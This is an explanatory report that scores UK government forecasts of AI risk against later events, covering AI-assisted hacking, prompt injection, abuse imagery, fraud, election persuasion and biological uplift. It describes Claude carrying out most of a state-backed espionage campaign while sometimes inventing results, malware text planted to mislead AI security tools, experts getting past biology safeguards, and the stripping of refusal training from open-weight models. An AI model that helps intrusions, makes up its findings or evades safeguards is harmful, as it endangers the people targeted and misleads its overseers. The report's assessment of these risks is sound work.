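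The remark about immature vulnerability discovery described 2023 and was not a forecast, but it soon went out of date. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI system in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, plus some they had not known about.

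Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show similar progress across cyber skills. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. Two years later the best models completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires at least ten years' experience.

Being good at separate tasks did not make a model a competent attacker, though. The institute also built a practice network where models had to carry out a long series of actions. They increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for secondary-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

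### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The hardest test for the 25–35% forecast of fully automated hacking is a case that Anthropic, which develops Claude, detected in mid-September 2025 and made public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

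Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude's work included lateral movement, where the NCSC had predicted only minimal uplift for even the most capable states.

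Claude also sometimes made up results, such as credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts were sceptical. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details. The company has a commercial interest here, because its report also recommends AI for cyber defence.

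These doubts are serious, but if Anthropic exaggerated, the attack was less automated than it seemed and the forecast looks more accurate. Taking the report at face value is the harder test of the forecast, so it makes sense to judge the forecast that way.

If "fully" means that no human takes part after choosing a target, the forecast was right. People made decisions at several points in the campaign, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that nobody had reported an end-to-end AI attack in the real world. On a looser reading, AI would have to do only the technical work, with people giving approval. The campaign came very close to that by the end of 2025, though Claude's false results still had to be checked. A third reading, that AI would take over hacking in general, was far from true.

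The cutoff date matters only under the looser reading. The September campaign came after both the end of 2024 and April 2025, when the assessment's 18 months ran out, so the forecast was plainly right by either date.

On balance, full automation did not happen, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who had called it a "remote chance" (2.5%) would have scored better, at less than 0.001, but would have been lucky. 25–35% looks like a sensible estimate, because AI did most of an operation within the forecast period.

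### Attacks on AI systems

The assessment also warned that organisations would create new weaknesses by building AI into important systems. Adoption grew. The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 a rising share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

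Attackers began using prompt injection, the hijacking of a model through text, in real operations. By May 2025 the NCSC judged that it could already help them get from an AI system into the systems around it. The Google Threat Intelligence Group observed attackers using FRUITSHELL, a program for controlling compromised computers. It contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. Google does not report whether this worked, so the case shows that attackers were trying prompt injection but gives little indication of how much damage it did.

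A model's resistance to attacks depended more on how much effort its company had put into defences than on the model's general ability. The UK AI Security Institute measured resistance using attacks collected in a public competition and found that ability explained only about 10% of the variation.

There is less evidence on corrupted training. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had established whether attackers could tamper with a model's development in practice. The assessment was right to list prompt injection as a coming problem, but data poisoning was still mostly confined to research when the forecast period ended.

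### After the horizon

The forecast about open-weight models still held in 2026 but was less reassuring. Since January the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The lag in cyber skills was slightly longer. In August the UK institute estimated it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An October analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model.

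Anthropic could end the September 2025 campaign's use of Claude by banning the accounts involved, but no company can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines. If downloadable models stay about half a year behind the leading ones, defenders have about that long to prepare after each advance in hacking ability before these attackers can use it.

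## Were its forecasts about crime, public trust and terrorism right?

The UK Government correctly forecast that criminals would take up generative AI and that attackers would still need physical materials. Its forecast that political risks would grow to match digital ones looks wrong.

These verdicts are less certain than the ones on AI progress. If fraud rises while criminals are using AI more, the cause might be something else, such as more people shopping online. Confirming a forecast that AI would worsen a crime therefore requires showing that criminals used AI more, that the crime increased and that AI caused at least part of the increase, for which the evidence is usually weakest.

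### Child sexual abuse images

AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased sharply. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds and removes such material online, confirmed 42 reports containing realistic AI images in 2023 and 193 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. It confirmed 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover many images, so counts of individual files are rather different.

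| Realistic material the IWF confirmed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI-generated material | 193 | 491 |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| All reports, AI-generated or not | 291,730 | 312,030 |

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos together rose by 14%. All of that growth came from video, while still images fell by about a third. Some of the fall may be due to missed detections, because in 2024 analysts labelled an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicated this. In 2025, an overly polished look was no longer a reliable sign of an AI image, as many were as grainy and badly lit as real photographs, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

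The material also became more sophisticated, as the assessment had predicted. The first AI videos the charity found, in early 2024, put a known victim's face onto adult pornography. By the end of 2025 offenders were making films with several characters, scene changes and artificial children's voices, according to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026). Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

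AI-generated material accounts for very little of the overall growth in abuse material. Total reports rose by about 20,300 in 2025, while reports with realistic AI material rose by 298, or 1.5% of the increase. AI material made up about 1% of the criminal images that year and 5% of the videos. These figures depend on where the IWF's analysts look, and the charity warns against treating them as a measure of global prevalence.

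AI-generated child sexual abuse images do not seem to have replaced those made without AI. Stop It Now, a UK helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour, said the number of people telling it they had used AI to view or create abuse images had doubled in a year. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that 91% of those who had accessed AI images had also seen images of real children made without AI, though people who ring a helpline may not be typical offenders.

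The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse rose again after the forecast period. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

### Fraud and impersonation

Individual cases show how AI can help fraudsters. In early 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about £20 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. It is much less clear from national statistics how often frauds like this happen.

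Confirmed payment frauds in the UK rose by 37% between 2023 and 2025, to 4.06 million, while losses rose by about 10%, to £1.28 billion. The figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from banks and card companies. Most of the extra cases involved stolen card details. The losses in these cases were often small, and the criminal had often tricked the victim into revealing a one-time passcode. A chatbot could help with that kind of trick, but the trade body's fraud categories don't show whether the criminal used AI.

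Losses fell for the scams that voice cloning should help most. Criminals posing as bank staff or police stole £78.9 million in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, and £55.5 million in 2025. "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as the victim's boss, cost UK victims £5.6 million in 2025, far less than Arup lost to fraudsters in Hong Kong in one day.

Criminals may still have been using AI. UK Finance partly credits banks' investment in prevention, and better defences could hide a rise in attempts. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that partnered on the report, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025. It attributes some of the scams' growing sophistication to AI, but it gives no figure for AI's share and sells products against such scams.

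Losses from investment, romance and purchase scams each reached a record high in 2025. These scams depend on winning a victim's trust, sometimes over months, and a language model can keep up a conversation cheaply. But victims may take years to realise what has happened, so some losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began before the assessment was published.

The United States has a direct count of AI-related internet crime complaints, but only for one year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, about 2% of all the internet crime complaints the bureau received, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AARP, the US organisation for older people, notes that the rest included calls in which scammers used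 cloned voices to pose as a relative in distress.

The count covers complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. It will miss victims who never realised a voice or message was artificial, and the FBI says the total may be too low. It may also include some people who wrongly blamed AI.

If the figures are taken at face value, AI accounts for a modest part of the rise in reported losses, which grew from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Even if criminals could not have stolen any of the money in AI-related cases without AI, it would explain only about 11% of that growth. Losses had also more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

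The main crime forecast, rated 80–90% likely, was that AI would increase the frequency and sophistication of eight kinds of crime. It was right about abuse images and probably right about scams, although AI's effect on fraud seems smaller than the alarm about it suggested. A strict marker could object that nobody has shown an increase for all eight. If the forecast is marked correct, its Brier score is about 0.02. The companion forecast, that criminals would adopt AI at the same rate as everyone else, cannot be scored because nobody surveys criminals the way pollsters survey the public.

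### How much of the web is synthetic?

The suggestion that synthetic media could form a large proportion of online content by 2026 was not new. In the discussion paper, DSIT cited Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes for a similar claim.

The forecast came true early for text. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the search-marketing company Graphite, examined 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. Graphite used a detector, a model trained on human and AI writing to estimate which of the two a passage resembles, and classed an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By that measure, AI articles reached about half of new articles in November 2024 and then levelled off. When Graphite tested the detector on articles from before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of them.

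The share of pages counted as AI-written depends heavily on the definition. Ahrefs, another search-marketing company, ran its own detector on 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025. About 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Most had a mixture, which could mean anything from an AI draft that a person lightly edited to a person's draft in which AI tidied a few sentences.

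Both studies measured what people published, not what they read. Graphite also found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written. Neither study covered images or video, which account for most of the worry about deepfakes. The claim was therefore right about newly published text but is unproven for the content people see.

### Elections and persuasion

The UK, the United States, the European Union and many other places held elections in 2024, the year after the assessment, and AI had little visible effect on the results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 cases of widely spread AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election that July, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that this material had changed a result, but they did see signs of damage to trust, including voters who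 were unsure whether genuine political content was real.

Voters made more use of AI as a source of information. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The institute also ran two randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Chatbots and searches increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount. On this evidence, chatbots did not leave voters less informed, but other studies have found worse effects, so the question remains open.

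Experiments show much larger effects when a model is used to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade made a bigger difference, increasing its effect by up to 51%. According to the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Small open-weight models trained to persuade could rival much larger ones, so many more campaigns could use the technique.

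Attention is a large part of the reason AI can persuade so well in experiments without visibly changing elections. Study participants agree to discuss an issue, while voters can scroll past a bot or close the window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Their 3,160 participants had a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

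Voters also hear from rival parties, journalists and friends, which probably weakens the effect further. Changing someone's opinion on one policy may not change their vote either. Small effects are also hard to detect in an election. If AI had swayed half a percent of voters in 2024, researchers could hardly have separated that from everything else in the campaign, though it might have decided a close contest.

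The assessment also warned that synthetic media could erode public trust in government. Trust was already very low in autumn 2023, when 45% of people told the British Social Attitudes survey that they almost never trusted governments to put the nation's needs above their party's interests, up 22 points since 2020. Trust remained poor in 2024, but most of the fall came before realistic synthetic media was common, so political scandals and the rising cost of living are more likely explanations. AI may have lowered trust slightly, but nobody has isolated such an effect.

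Political and societal risks therefore did not become "as significant as digital risks" by the end of 2025, at least in the harms researchers could measure. Someone who gives great weight to slow damage to public debate could disagree, and the assessment did not include a method for comparing harms as different as stealing a pension and misleading a voter.

### Mistakes by institutions

A decision about a football match is a well-documented UK example of what the assessment called insecure use. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of public events, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The intelligence that West Midlands Police had supplied in favour of the ban referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

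The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this and said the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Officers had failed to check it. The case closely resembles the danger described in the assessment, in which a large organisation acts on a model's invented answer. But the match may not have decided the outcome, because the police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured.

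There is less evidence for the forecast about physical risks. By the end of 2025, there was no well-documented case of generative AI causing physical damage to a power station, water supply or other critical infrastructure. The assessment predicted only that the risk was likely to rise, and wider use of AI makes that plausible. However, the growth in AI agents that the institute measured was in finance, where a mistake can lose money but will not cause physical damage.

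### Attackers who consulted chatbots

At least two bombers in the United States used chatbots while preparing attacks in 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers had contained information already available online. In May, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after researching explosives with an AI chat program. The FBI called the Palm Springs bombing terrorism but treated the Las Vegas explosion mainly as a suicide.

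Attackers used AI in planning in both cases, which the assessment had described only as a possibility. The cases are weak evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, because both men might have found the same information with a search engine. The Palm Springs attack also depended on materials that no chatbot could provide. Prosecutors alleged that an accomplice had shipped Bartkus large quantities of a chemical used in explosives.

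Neither attack was sophisticated in the assessment's sense of the word, and no known attacker used generative AI to get around the need for specialised materials. The forecast that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle, rated 95–100% likely, was right, with a Brier score below 0.001.

### Chemical and biological knowledge

Lack of knowledge became less of a barrier. At the start of 2024, models began to outscore experts with doctorates on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 they exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. The experts averaged only 38%, so the test was hard. Models also became nearly 90% better than experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in an experiment.

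The institute then tested whether this helped people without scientific training. Some used an AI model to write instructions for a virology experiment, and others used only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about one in three would succeed with AI. This partly settles the discussion paper's doubt about whether AI helped more than a web search.

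Someone with a feasible plan can still easily fail at the experiment. The institute reports that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more persistent participants may have both asked the model more questions and succeeded more often, so that pattern alone does not show that using the model more improved their chances.

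A randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, gives a better test. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on a series of biology tasks in the summer of 2025. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6, so it may not have helped.

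The two sets of results fit the assessment's view that tacit knowledge would remain a barrier. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much later models might help.

The assessment was also right that safeguards varied. The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the protections of every system it tested, but the effort required changed quickly. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biological questions, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Safeguards on open-weight models improved much less, because anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring.
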